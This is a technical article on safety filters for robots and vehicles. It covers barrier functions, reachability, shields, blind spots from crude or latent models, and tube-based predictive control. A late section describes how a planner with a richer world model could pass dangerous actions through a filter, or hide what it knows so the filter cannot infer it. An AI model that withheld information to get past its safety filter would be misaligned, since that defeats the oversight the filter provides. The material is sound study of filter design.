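# When a safety filter's model of the world is cruder than the planner's

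## What the filter predicts and what the planner predicts

A safety filter checks each action an automated system is about to take, and corrects or blocks the ones it predicts to be dangerous. Engineers fit safety filters to aircraft, cars, drones and robot arms. The proposed actions, or proposals, come from a planner, which may be a search procedure, a policy trained on data, a language-model agent or a human pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes this arrangement as a split between performance and safety, in which the planner pursues the task and the filter passes proposals through unaltered unless they conflict with a safety constraint. The same arrangement can cover conversation. In an example from *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the proposal is a sentence, which the filter amends to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

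A planner has to estimate how far an action will advance the task, while a filter has to predict only whether danger can follow. Some planners use a world model, usually a neural network that has learned to predict what will follow from an action; a human pilot relies on experience. The filter's model, its own description of how the world responds to actions, is often much simpler than whatever the planner relies on. The difference between what a model predicts and what happens is its model error. Some errors in the filter's model only make it a little too cautious, while others let a dangerous action through.

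### The safe set and the backup policy

A filter must check whether the system can still avoid damage after an action, as well as whether the action does damage now. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall, moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but no available action can prevent a crash. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state where nothing has gone wrong yet, from the safe set, which contains only states from which the system can stay out of danger indefinitely.

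The safe set has a formal property called control invariance. For a system in state *x*, the filter's model predicts that action *u* leads to the next state *f(x, u)*. A set *S* is control invariant if every *x* in *S* has at least one allowed action *u* for which *f(x, u)* is also in *S*. A filter that keeps the system inside such a set always has a safe action available. Because the definition depends on *f*, a different model can give a different safe set.

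A car approaching an obstacle illustrates this. If the car has speed *v* and decelerates at a constant rate *a*, it stops in a distance of *v*²/2*a*, so at distance *d* from the obstacle it is in the safe set when *v*² ≤ 2*ad*. With *v* = 20 m/s and *a* = 6 m/s², the stopping distance is 400/12, or about 33 m. A filter whose model fixes *a* at 6 m/s² puts the edge of the safe set at 33 m for this speed, regardless of road conditions.

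When the filter refuses a proposal, a backup policy takes control of the system. For the car, this policy is full braking. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines a backup policy by two requirements. The policy must be able to hold the system forever in a small region already known to be safe. It must also be able to bring the system into that region from the surrounding states within a fixed time, without breaking a constraint on the way. For a car, the region is standstill. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest a circle that it can keep flying.

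### Three designs

A barrier function is a function *h(x)* that is non-negative in the safe set and negative outside it. The filter limits how fast *h* may fall by requiring its rate of change to stay above −α*h*, where α is a positive constant, so the limit tightens as the system nears the edge. (The general form allows other increasing functions of *h*.) For the car, *h* = 2*ad* − *v*², and the condition becomes an upper limit on acceleration of α*h*/(2*v*) − *a*. Take α = 1 per second, a speed of 20 m/s and *a* = 6 m/s². At 60 m from the obstacle, the filter still allows the car to speed up at 2 m/s². At 45 m it requires gentle braking of 2.5 m/s², and at about 33 m it requires full braking of 6 m/s². Among the actions that meet the limit, the filter picks the one closest to the proposal. This design needs a model of how the state is changing at the present moment, usually one in which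 the action enters linearly, because the search for the closest action is then quick. Finding a valid *h* is harder, and Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, call it an open research question, especially for systems with limited actuators.

Reachability analysis computes the safe set, so a designer doesn't have to guess it. It assigns each state a value *V(x)*, the closest the system will come to failure if it does everything it can to avoid failing. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, write the rule as *V(x)* = min{ℓ(*x*), max over *u* of *V(f(x, u))*}, where ℓ(*x*) measures the present distance from failure and is negative once failure has occurred. If *V* is negative, failure is certain. The filter lets the planner act while *V* is positive and takes over when *V* reaches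 zero. The method needs a model that holds over the whole range of states and, to account for disturbances such as wind, a bound on them. Wabersich and colleagues computed the safe set for a pendulum, whose state is an angle and a speed, on a grid of 101 by 201 points in about a minute on a laptop. With four state variables, an equally fine grid would need about 400 million points instead of 20,000.

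A predictive filter searches for a backup path at each step instead of working out the safe set in advance. A backup path is a sequence of actions that starts with the proposed action, breaks no constraint, and ends in a region where the system can safely stay. If the filter finds one, it lets the proposal through. If not, it substitutes the nearest action that does begin such a path. Having a path is enough, even if the system never follows it to the end, because the rest of it is still available at the next step if the filter finds no new one. This design needs a model that a computer can simulate many steps ahead in the time between two actions.

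Wabersich and colleagues ran all three on the pendulum, with an input that applied full torque one way and then the other for six seconds. Every filter started from the exact equations of motion, yet they changed the input by somewhat different amounts. A predictive filter that looked 20 steps ahead changed it least, and one that looked only two steps ahead changed it most. These differences were small compared with the gap between all of them and a hypothetical ideal filter, which had every future input in advance and needed to intervene only during the first 1.8 seconds. Kim and colleagues give one reason why filters that rely on a backup policy intervene more than necessary. These filters test whether the backup maneuver is feasible, but the planner's own next moves might also have been safe. So a false refusal, the blocking of a safe action, does not prove that the filter's model is wrong.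 But if a filter computes correctly, on time and from good measurements, and still lets a dangerous action through (a false acceptance), the fault must lie in the model.

### How a model comes to be crude, and why designers accept it

In the mildest case, the model has the right equations but a wrong parameter value. Wabersich and colleagues point out that two cars of the same type differ because of manufacturing tolerances, wear and replacement parts. *LBA-CBF* (2026) addresses a harder case, in which the parameter can change while the robot is running and no sensor measures it directly.

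A model can also lack a state, a quantity that affects what happens next. For example, it may omit brake pressure, which takes time to build up. At 20 m/s, a lag of half a second adds 10 m to the stopping distance. Control engineers call such omissions unmodeled dynamics. Sometimes a state is missing because the sensors can't measure it. An ordinary color camera, for instance, does not register temperature, one of the examples in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025). Other models leave out an actor. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robotics, describes a robot that reaches for an object using an outdated position estimate, which becomes dangerous once a person's hand enters the workspace.

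Learned filters are crude in a less visible way. An encoder compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, called the latent, and the filter makes predictions about the latent. Nakamura and colleagues, who built such filters, write that the robot can guarantee it will avoid failure only "in its representation of the world". That representation can be badly wrong in situations outside the training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) shows a learned model predicting that a robot heading toward failure would jump to a safe position.

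One reason to keep the filter's model crude is speed. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a system in which the filter runs 200 times a second and has no model of the task, while the predictive planner runs 20 times a second. The filter can therefore react sooner to a newly revealed obstacle.

Filters also use simple models because their safety is easier to prove. The mathematics that guarantees a safe set works best on small, regular models, and regulators ask for strong guarantees. Hobbs and colleagues cite the standard in commercial aviation, which demands protection against any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. Nobody can show by testing that a large neural network meets that standard. A small filter with a fixed recovery maneuver is much easier to verify, and engineers need not repeat the work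 each time someone updates the planner.

There is also a reason to keep the filter's model separate even when a better one is available. Suppose the filter used the planner's world model, and that model wrongly predicted that a bridge would hold a truck. The planner would propose the crossing and the filter would approve it. According to Gao and colleagues, filtering is effective only if the filter's failure modes are sufficiently independent of the planner's. A crude model based on basic physics may predict worse on average but still catch the bridge error, though its independence helps only where it is right.

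### Sound and unsound simplifications

A very crude model can still be safe to rely on if it allows for everything that can really happen. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield, which is a safety filter for an agent that learns by trial and reward, from a small abstraction of the agent's environment. They require the abstraction to be conservative, meaning that any sequence of events that can occur in the real environment must also be possible in the abstraction. For a single step, let *R(x, u)* be the set of states that can really follow action *u* in state *x*, and *M(x, u)* the set that the filter's model allows. Then *M(x, u)* must contain all of *R(x, u)* for every state and action.

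The filter accepts *u* only if every state in *M(x, u)* lies in the safe set. If *M* includes every state that can actually follow, the system stays in the safe set, and the same argument guarantees safety at each later step. If *M* also includes states that cannot occur, they can only make the filter refuse more actions, so the model is cautious but sound. If *M* leaves out something that can happen, the filter never checks that outcome and may accept an action that leads straight out of the safe set. The model is then unsound, and the situations in which it causes false acceptances make up the filter's blind spot.

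Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the sound case with a hot-water tank that holds 100 liters and must neither overflow nor run dry. The learner's job is to save energy, and energy use depends in some unknown way on how full the tank is. The shield's model leaves out energy and specifies only that the open valve lets in between 1 and 2 liters a second, that between 0 and 1 flows out, and that each valve setting lasts at least three seconds. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve above 93 liters, because three seconds at the highest inflow with no outflow would add 6. Most of the time the real inflow is lower, so some of these refusals are unnecessary, but the tank never overflows. If the real valve could pass 3 liters a second, opening it at 93 liters could bring the level to 102, and the shield would still allow it.

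Alshiekh and colleagues construct the shield by solving a game against the environment, and they count any state in which the environment has departed from the abstraction as a win for the shield. Their proof therefore shows that a safety violation can occur only after the abstraction has turned out to be incorrect. After that point, the guarantee gives no reason to trust the actions the shield permits.

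Whether a real model meets the requirement is an empirical question, and it is often hard to answer because nobody has a complete list of what a physical system can do. Gao and colleagues single out contact-rich manipulation, where a robot pushes and grips things, as a setting in which a faithful abstraction is difficult to build. Filters that allow for a bounded disturbance face a similar problem. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) notes that their guarantees depend on the designer specifying the bound properly. Designers can add a margin of extra distance, or compute a tube around the predicted path that must contain the real one, but either method can fail if the model's error is larger than the method allows for.

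The car's filter assumes braking at 6 m/s², so at 20 m/s it steps in at the last moment, 33 m from the obstacle. On a dry road that assumption is correct and the car stops just in time. The filter's arithmetic is also correct on a wet road, but its model doesn't account for the tires managing only 4 m/s² there. The car then needs 50 m to stop and hits the obstacle at about 11.6 m/s, or 42 km/h. In general, the impact speed is *v*√(1 − *a*ᵣ/*a*ₘ), where *v* is the initial speed, *a*ᵣ the real braking rate and *a*ₘ the rate in the model. With these braking rates, the impact speed is 58 percent of the initial speed, however fast the car was going.

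A filter that always assumes braking of 4 m/s² intervenes 50 m from the obstacle and is safe on both roads. On the dry road, however, it prevents the car from holding 20 m/s between 50 m and 33 m from the obstacle, although the car could still stop. At 33 m it allows only about 16 m/s. The filter is safe only on roads with at least as much grip as the wet one. On ice that allows braking of 2 m/s², the car would need 100 m to stop.

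The braking rate of 4 is cautious for the obstacle ahead, because weak brakes are the worst case there. But if a truck is following closely, the worst case may be that the car brakes harder than predicted, and a model with only that rate leaves this out. A sound model would have to allow every rate from 4 to 6 and check each danger against the rate that is worst for it. A sensor that distinguishes wet roads from dry ones could recover the lost 17 m, provided that it never classifies a wet road as dry.

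## Theory: dangers the filter's model cannot represent

The car's filter failed on the wet road because one number in its model was wrong. That error would have shown up as soon as the car braked, because the car would have slowed less than predicted. When a model leaves out a whole state, there may be no such evidence. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) constructs a system in which the filter's predictions are correct at every moment while the physical system becomes arbitrarily unsafe. It also shows which hidden states cause this and what a filter can still guarantee with less troublesome ones.

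In an experiment in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and a filter had to lift the pan before the wax overheated. The filter always succeeded with an infrared camera. With only a color camera, it failed in 17 of 20 trials because its latent contained little information about temperature. The experiment left open when a learned latent contains enough information for control. Mootz and colleagues take up this question and answer it for safety.

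### Certificates and fibers

Let *x* be the full physical state, and let *h(x)* now denote its true safety, which is negative when the state is unsafe. The filter receives only the latent *z* = *E(x)*, where the encoder *E* discards part of *x*. It evaluates safety with its own barrier function, φ(*z*).

Mootz and colleagues call φ a certificate if φ(*E(x)*) ≤ *h(x)* for every state *x* that the system can reach. A certificate can understate safety but never overstate it, so the physical system is safe whenever φ is non-negative.

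Many states can share a latent, and the set of all states that share one is called a fiber. Since φ has only one value on each fiber, a certificate can be no higher than the true safety of the worst reachable state there. Suppose three reachable states share a latent and have true safety 0.8, 0.5 and −0.2. No certificate can exceed −0.2 at that latent, so the filter has to treat all three as dangerous. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) estimates from recorded data how many safe actions a filter must refuse for this reason. It also points out that a second encoder can recover information that the first one dropped, but not information that the sensors never supplied. For example, if two pans of the wax at different temperatures look the same in color images, retraining on those images cannot fully replace a thermometer.

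### An exact model of a failing system

The example of Mootz and colleagues has two state variables, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and an action *u*:

d*x*₁/d*t* = *u* + *c*·*x*₂

d*x*₂/d*t* = *b*·*x*₁ − *a*·*x*₂

The encoder keeps *x*₁ and discards *x*₂, so *z* = *x*₁. True safety depends on both variables through *h* = 1 − *x*₁ − *k*·*x*₂, where *k* is a positive constant. The constant *b* sets how strongly the visible *x*₁ drives the hidden *x*₂, and *c* sets how strongly *x*₂ drives *x*₁. When nothing drives *x*₂, it decays if *a* is positive and grows if *a* is negative.

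Now let *c* be zero and *a* negative. The filter's model is d*z*/d*t* = *u*, which is exactly how *x*₁ moves. Its barrier function is 1 − *z*, a sensible choice for anyone who doesn't know about *x*₂. Suppose the controller applies no action and *x*₁ starts at zero. If *x*₂ also starts at zero, nothing moves and true safety stays at 1. If *x*₂ starts slightly above zero, it grows exponentially while *x*₁ stays at zero.

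With *k* = 1, a growth rate of 1 per second and a starting value of 0.01, the hidden variable is 0.01·e^*t* and true safety is 1 − 0.01·e^*t*. True safety reaches zero when e^*t* = 100, after about 4.6 seconds.

| Time (s) | Filter's reading, 1 − *x*₁ | Prediction error | Hidden *x*₂ | True safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
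| 4.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 4.03 | −3.03 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 29.8 | −28.8 |

A better barrier function would not help. The latent stays at *z* = 0 throughout, so any φ keeps the single value φ(0). For φ to be a certificate, φ(0) could not exceed true safety at any moment of the second run. But true safety in that run eventually falls below any number, so no value of φ(0) is low enough.

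The same argument applies to any monitor that computes its output from the history of latents and actions. The safe run and the unsafe run produce identical histories, so the monitor must give the same output for both, however long its memory. Stopping the system when the filter's predictions disagree with what happens would not help, because here they never disagree. A designer can only fix this by changing what the encoder keeps or what the sensors measure.

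### Three conditions for impossibility

Mootz and colleagues prove that three conditions together rule out every certificate. The hidden variable is unobservable, meaning that it never affects the latent. It is also unstable, so it grows without being driven. True safety is unbounded below along the fiber, so the unseen part of the state can make the system arbitrarily unsafe.

If *c* is not zero, *x*₂ influences the motion of *x*₁, and the filter can calculate *x*₂ as (d*z*/d*t* − *u*)/*c*. Dividing by a small *c* magnifies measurement error. With *c* = 0.01, an error of 0.02 in the measured rate of change becomes an error of 2 in the estimate of *x*₂. A slight influence is enough in principle, but sensor noise may swamp it in practice. Mootz and colleagues leave open how much noise and delay the estimate can tolerate as the influence shrinks.

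If *a* is positive and *x*₁ stays within limits, *x*₂ stays within limits too. The filter can then allow for the worst value *x*₂ could have.

Replacing *x*₂ in the safety function with tanh(*x*₂), so that *h* = 1 − *x*₁ − *k*·tanh(*x*₂), shows what the third condition contributes. The hidden variable is still invisible and unstable, but because tanh never exceeds 1, it can now lower true safety by at most *k*. The function φ(*z*) = 1 − *z* − *k* is therefore a certificate. With *k* = 0.5, the filter keeps *x*₁ at or below 0.5, and the system is safe no matter how large *x*₂ becomes.

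The drawback is that the filter always acts as if the worst had already happened. If *k* were 2, it would have to keep *x*₁ at or below −1. In a system that can only operate with *x*₁ above zero, the certificate would still be valid, but the filter would refuse everything.

A filter can also cause a hidden problem. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) studies barrier-function filters that enforce their constraint correctly, but whose corrections push another part of the system toward infinity when it would have stayed within limits without the filter. In the example of Mootz and colleagues, by contrast, the filter does not cause the growth, which occurs even when no action is taken.

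### The margin for model error

The positive result builds on *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which examines how far an inaccurate latent model can weaken a barrier function.

The constant γ measures the model's inaccuracy as the largest gap between the latent's actual rate of change and the rate the filter's model predicts, over all states in the region of interest. A second constant, *L*, is the most that φ can change per unit of change in the latent. Model error can therefore make φ fall at most *L*γ per second faster than predicted.

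The filter chooses actions for which the predicted rate of change of φ is at least −αφ, where α is the usual positive constant in a barrier-function filter. The true rate of change is then at least −αφ − *L*γ. When φ drops to −*L*γ/α, this lower bound is zero, so φ can fall no further. With *L* = 0.5, γ = 0.4 and α = 4, for example, φ can drop to −0.05 but not below.

This limits φ, which is a function of the latent. To draw a conclusion about the physical system, Lutkus and colleagues require that no unsafe state map to any latent the filter might accept, including those in the margin. In the failing system above, every latent has an unsafe state on its fiber, so no latent qualifies, and their theorem, though still correct, gives no guarantee about the physical system.

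### The fiber defect and the transfer bound

Mootz and colleagues replace that all-or-nothing requirement with a number. On each fiber they pick one reachable state as a reference and write it *x*_z. The fiber defect *D(z)* is the largest amount by which true safety at any other reachable state on the fiber falls below true safety at the reference:

*D(z)* = sup [*h*(*x*_z) − *h(x)*], taken over all reachable *x* with *E(x)* = *z*

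"Sup" is the least upper bound, in effect the maximum. States safer than the reference don't count. If true safety is the same everywhere on a fiber, the defect there is zero. *D̄* is the largest defect over all reachable fibers.

The theorem needs φ to satisfy the barrier condition on the filter's model, *D̄* to be finite, and φ(*z*) to be no higher than true safety at the reference state of each fiber. If the system starts with φ at or above −*L*γ/α, then at all later times

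*h(x)* ≥ −(*L*γ/α + *D̄*)

The proof has three steps. True safety at the actual state is at most *D̄* below true safety at the reference state, true safety at the reference state is at least φ, and φ is at least −*L*γ/α by the argument about model error. The discarded information enters in the first step, through *D̄*, and an accurate model does not reduce *D̄*.

Because the bound is negative, it limits how unsafe the system can become but does not guarantee that it stays safe. To guarantee safety, the filter must enforce a stricter barrier function, φ − *L*γ/α − *D̄*. The designer must then recheck that the system has actions that satisfy the barrier condition at the tighter boundary.

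Mootz and colleagues illustrate the defect by holding *x*₁ at 0.5, with *b* = 1, *k* = 0.5 and *x*₂ starting anywhere between −0.5 and 0.8. The filter's reading, 1 − *x*₁, is 0.5 throughout. If the decay rate *a* is 0.8, the hidden variable *x*₂ settles toward 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so it never exceeds its highest starting value, 0.8. With *x*₂ = 0 as the reference, the defect is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and true safety is at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. If *a* is 0.5, *x*₂ can climb toward 1 and true safety can fall to zero. If *a* is 0.25, *x*₂ climbs toward 2 and true safety falls toward −0.5, so even a stable hidden variable can be dangerous when it decays slowly.

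### Detectability

Detectability separates the hopeless cases from the others. A system is detectable from a set of measurements if everything the measurements fail to reveal dies out by itself. Engineers usually state this in terms of modes, which are patterns of motion that each grow or decay at their own rate. In a detectable system, every mode that does not decay affects the measurements. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* that a controller acting only on the latent can stabilize a linear system exactly when the system is detectable from that latent, provided that the actions can stabilize it and the sensors supply enough information in the first place.

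Mootz and colleagues need a weaker condition for safety, because a hidden mode may grow if true safety does not depend on it. They call the safety function safety-detectable when true safety does not depend on any hidden mode that fails to decay. Two results follow for linear systems, as long as the visible part of the state stays within limits and true safety is a linear function of the state plus a constant. If the safety function is safety-detectable, the defect is finite and the transfer bound holds. If it is not, no continuous certificate exists, except in degenerate cases where every run grows safer without limit. The test uses only the encoder, the equations of motion and the safety function, so once the encoder exists, a designer can run it before training a controller or a barrier function.

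The dividing line leaves out modes that neither grow nor decay, because these can either stay bounded or grow without limit when driven. With *a* = 0 and *x*₁ held at 0.5, the hidden variable in the example increases by 0.5 every second forever, although it would stay constant if nothing drove it.

For nonlinear systems, the paper gives a sufficient condition for the defect to be finite. Suppose the hidden part of the state starts within a distance *V*₀ of zero, contracts at a rate of at least *a*, and is pushed by the visible part at a speed of at most κ. It then never gets farther from zero than *V*₀ + κ/*a*. Two states on the same fiber are at most twice that far apart, so the defect is at most that separation times the steepest slope of *h* along the fiber. Detectability makes the defect finite, but whether the defect is small enough to leave the filter any room depends on the sizes of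 *V*₀, κ, *a* and the slope.

Ordinary training does not ensure detectability. Toso and colleagues study world models that learn to predict their own next latent. An extra loss term keeps the latents spread out so that the encoder cannot map every image to the same latent. They construct linear systems in which an encoder achieves the lowest possible training loss while discarding every unstable mode. The decaying modes are perfectly predictable from one another and varied enough to satisfy the extra term, so the loss does not penalize dropping the rest. They fix this by also training the model to reconstruct the actions taken between two latents, which forces the encoder to keep whatever the actions can influence. This would not help with a danger that grows regardless of what the robot does, as *x*₂ does when *b* = 0.

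A simulation by Mootz and colleagues of a cart balancing a pole shows how plausible this failure is. The encoder keeps the pole's angle and its rate of change, which are all a controller needs to keep the pole up, but drops the cart's position and speed. The cart is safe as long as it stays on the track, which ends 2 m from the center on each side. Two runs start with the same pole angle but different cart positions and speeds. Their latents, actions and prediction errors are identical, yet one cart leaves the track after 1.8 seconds and the other leaves at the opposite end after 9.0 seconds.

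They then train two kinds of encoder on the same task, 30 of each. One kind has an additional training term that makes the cart's position recoverable from the latent. Encoders with this term have a higher average model error (1.29 against 0.96), so anyone judging by that error would probably pick the wrong kind. Their median estimated fiber defect is lower (0.032 against 0.803). After both margins are subtracted, the bound would still give safety on some stretch of track for 29 of the 30 encoders with the term, and for none of the 29 usable encoders without it.

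The difference is in what the theory can establish about the encoders, since 59 of the 60 kept the cart on the track when they ran. The estimates come from samples, so they aren't proof for any particular encoder. The encoders also learned from the cart's true physical state, which a robot working from camera images doesn't have.

### A planner with access to the hidden state

Everything so far assumes that the controller acts only on the latent. Mootz and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and it fits a robot whose planner and filter share one encoder, but a planner with a richer world model than the filter's violates it. The following example shows what can happen then, using their system with constants chosen here for simplicity.

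If *b* = 1, *a* = 0.5, *c* = 0 and *k* = 1, then d*x*₂/d*t* = *x*₁ − 0.5·*x*₂ and true safety is 1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂. The filter checks only that *x*₁ is at most 1. The planner's model includes both variables, and its task rewards a high *x*₁, so it holds *x*₁ at 0.9, starting with *x*₂ at zero. Every check passes with a margin of 0.1, and the filter's model predicts *x*₁ perfectly. But *x*₂ climbs toward 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. True safety starts at 0.1, turns negative after about a tenth of a second and falls toward 1 − 0.9 − 1.8 = −1.7.

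The hidden variable is stable here, so a certificate is possible. Suppose the filter restricts |*x*₁| to at most 1/3, and |*x*₂| starts at no more than 2/3. When *x*₂ is at 2/3, its rate of change is at most 1/3 − 0.5 × 2/3 = 0, so it cannot rise. True safety is then never below 1 − 1/3 − 2/3 = 0. In the theorem's terms, the defect with *x*₂ = 0 as the reference is 2/3, and subtracting it from 1 − *x*₁ gives the new limit.

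The planner has lost two thirds of the positive range of *x*₁. Much of that loss is unavoidable, because any constant *x*₁ above 1/3 eventually makes the system unsafe. But a filter that measured *x*₂ could allow temporary excursions. For example, starting from *x*₂ = 0, the planner could safely hold *x*₁ at 0.6 for about 0.8 seconds before bringing it down. The filter without *x*₂ has to block this because it cannot determine whether the excursion has just begun. A designer who relied on the paper's general formula for contracting hidden states would lose even more, since for *x*₂ starting at zero it allows only |*x*₁| ≤ 1/5.

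The tighter limit works against any planner, even one that knows *x*₂, because the argument for it uses only the range of *x*₁. When the planner knows more than the filter, the transfer bound must also hold for any planner. But its defect covers only the states reachable under one particular controller, and a different controller may reach worse ones. The designer therefore has to include every state that some sequence of accepted actions could reach, and measure the model error over all of those actions too.

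A planner that knew nothing of *x*₂ and held *x*₁ at 0.9 would do the same damage, so extra knowledge is not what makes the planner dangerous in this example. A planner that knows *x*₂ can use that knowledge to keep the system safe where a less informed one could not. In the unstable version, where d*x*₂/d*t* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, a planner can keep *x*₁ equal to −2·*x*₂. The hidden variable then changes at the rate −*x*₂ and decays toward zero.

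### What the planner's actions reveal

That helpful planner also reveals *x*₂ to a filter whose model includes the rule that *x*₁ is always −2·*x*₂, because the filter can calculate *x*₂ as −*x*₁/2. Two runs with different hidden values no longer produce the same latents and actions, so the proof that no monitor can tell them apart does not apply.

*People as Sensors* (Afolabi, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues, 2017) describes a practical version in road traffic, where another car blocks an automated car's view of a crosswalk. The other driver can see whether a pedestrian is there, so the automated car can use Bayes' rule to treat that driver's behavior as evidence. Suppose there is a pedestrian 10 percent of the time, and the driver brakes hard in 90 percent of those cases but in only 5 percent of the others. Hard braking then raises the probability of a pedestrian from 10 to 67 percent. Afolabi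 and colleagues learned the real frequencies from 1,440 simulated encounters driven by five people, and the resulting maps of hidden areas were better than those from standard methods.

The inference depends on an accurate model of how the other driver, or the planner, behaves. Some behavior is also uninformative. *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (2021) gives the example of a driver at constant speed, who may have an open road ahead or may be following other traffic. Likewise, the planner that holds *x*₁ at 0.9 whatever *x*₂ does gives no information about *x*₂.

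A planner may do better by choosing actions that don't reveal what it knows. Game theorists have studied this in games between two opponents where only one knows the true state. In a game analyzed by Bressaud and Quas (2014), in *Dynamical Analysis of a Repeated Game with Incomplete Information*, the informed player can always make the best immediate move, but doing so reveals the state to the other player. *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* (2026) recounts a result by Aumann and Maschler that the informed player should sometimes reveal its information gradually. In an example from *State-Constrained Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information* (2024), the informed player moves as if it had no private information, then starts acting on it after a certain time. In these games, one player's gain is the other's loss. A planner has no reason to play this way unless its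 search or training rewards getting past the filter.

Even a cooperative planner can mislead a filter that learns from the planner's records. *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* (Jing and Nakahira, 2025) gives a small example. A hidden condition is good or bad with equal probability. A certain action is always safe when the condition is good, but safe only 10 percent of the time when it is bad. The operator who produced the data could see the condition and took the action only when it was good, so the action is safe every time in the records. When a controller takes the action without knowing the condition, the action is safe only 55 percent of the time.

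Jing and Nakahira also simulate a car on a road whose slipperiness varies. The recorded drivers could feel the road and braked harder where it was slippery, but the data did not include slipperiness. A barrier-function filter built on those records missed its target of 80 percent long-term safety, although every action it chose met its own safety condition. A filter with corrected estimates, which the simulation supplied directly, reached the target. To get those estimates from real records by Jing and Nakahira's method, an engineer would need measurements of an intermediate quantity through which the action has its entire effect.

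## Theory: bounding model error with tubes and margins

The margin *L*γ/α bounds how far a barrier function can fall when the filter's model is slightly wrong. A predictive filter must also account for prediction errors that can build up over time, because it accepts a proposal only after finding a whole backup path. If a plan runs up to a limit, a small error in the wrong direction takes the real system past it. Tube-based predictive control calculates how far the real path can stray from the planned one and allows only plans that stay at least that far from any limit.

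### Building the tube

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, use this method in a safety filter for linear systems. The filter's model is

*x*⁺ = *Ax* + *Bu* + *w*

Here *x*⁺ is the state one step after *x*, *u* is the action, and *A* and *B* are fixed matrices. The term *w* is the total error in the prediction *Ax* + *Bu*, and it doesn't have to be random noise. If the real system follows a complicated function *f(x, u)*, then *w* is the difference between *f(x, u)* and *Ax* + *Bu*. The designer must know a bounded set *W* that contains this difference for every state and action within the limits.

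A robot on a straight track makes a simple example:

*x*⁺ = *x* + *u* + *w*

Its position *x* must stay between −1 and 1. The action *u* is the distance it tries to move in one step, at most 0.5 either way, and *w* is at most 0.1 either way.

The filter first plans as if *w* were zero. This gives a nominal path *z*, which follows *z*⁺ = *Az* + *Bv* under the planned actions *v*. The error is *e* = *x* − *z*. If the robot carried out the planned actions unchanged, the errors would add up. After ten steps it could be a full unit from its planned position, which is the distance from the center of the track to either end.

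To prevent this, the filter corrects each planned action in proportion to the error:

*u* = *v* + *K*(*x* − *z*)

Subtracting the equation for *z* from the one for *x* gives

*e*⁺ = (*A* + *BK*)*e* + *w*

The planned action *v* has dropped out, so the error depends on the plan only through *w*. On the track, with *K* = −0.5, this becomes *e*⁺ = 0.5*e* + *w*. Each step halves the old error and adds at most 0.1 of new error.

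The designer looks for a set Ω that the error cannot leave. If *e* is in Ω and *w* is in *W*, the next error must be in Ω too. Control engineers call such a set robust positively invariant. On the track, the interval from −*s* to *s* qualifies if 0.5*s* + 0.1 ≤ *s*, so the smallest half-width is 0.2. The tube consists of a copy of Ω around every point of the nominal path, and a real state that starts inside the tube stays inside it.

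The table gives the largest error the robot can accumulate if it starts exactly on the nominal path.

| Steps | No feedback, *w* up to 0.1 | Feedback, *w* up to 0.1 | Feedback, *w* up to 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Never stops | no limit | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The next step, constraint tightening, keeps the nominal path far enough inside the limits that the whole tube fits. On the track, this lowers the path's limit from 1 to 0.8. Planned actions also need a tighter limit, because the robot must keep some of its power for corrections. The correction can be as large as 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so planned actions can be at most 0.4.

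A plan covers only a fixed number of steps, *N*, but the system must stay safe afterward. The terminal condition therefore requires the nominal path to end in a region where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely, again with room for the tube. Wabersich and Zeilinger point out that Ω can always serve as this region. The nominal path must then end exactly at zero, and the feedback *u* = *Kx* keeps the real state in Ω from then on. The robot on the track can stop anywhere, so its nominal path may end at any position between −0.8 and 0.8.

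### How the filter searches for a backup path

At each step the filter solves an optimization problem to find the action closest to the proposed one, among those that begin a valid backup path. With a tube, the path must follow the nominal model, obey the tightened limits and meet the terminal condition. The current state *x* must also lie in the tube around the path's starting point *z*₀, and the action must equal *v*₀ + *K*(*x* − *z*₀).

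Suppose the robot is at 0.7 and the planner proposes a move of 0.5, which would take it to 1.2. The filter can start the nominal path at 0.5, since 0.7 is within 0.2 of that. It plans a nominal move of 0.3, to the path's limit of 0.8. The correction is −0.5 × 0.2 = −0.1, so the action is 0.2. The robot ends up between 0.8 and 1.0, depending on *w*. No larger move would be safe, because *w* could add another 0.1, so in this case the tube restricts the planner no more than the uncertainty requires. A filter that always started its nominal path at the current position would have allowed a move of only 0.1.

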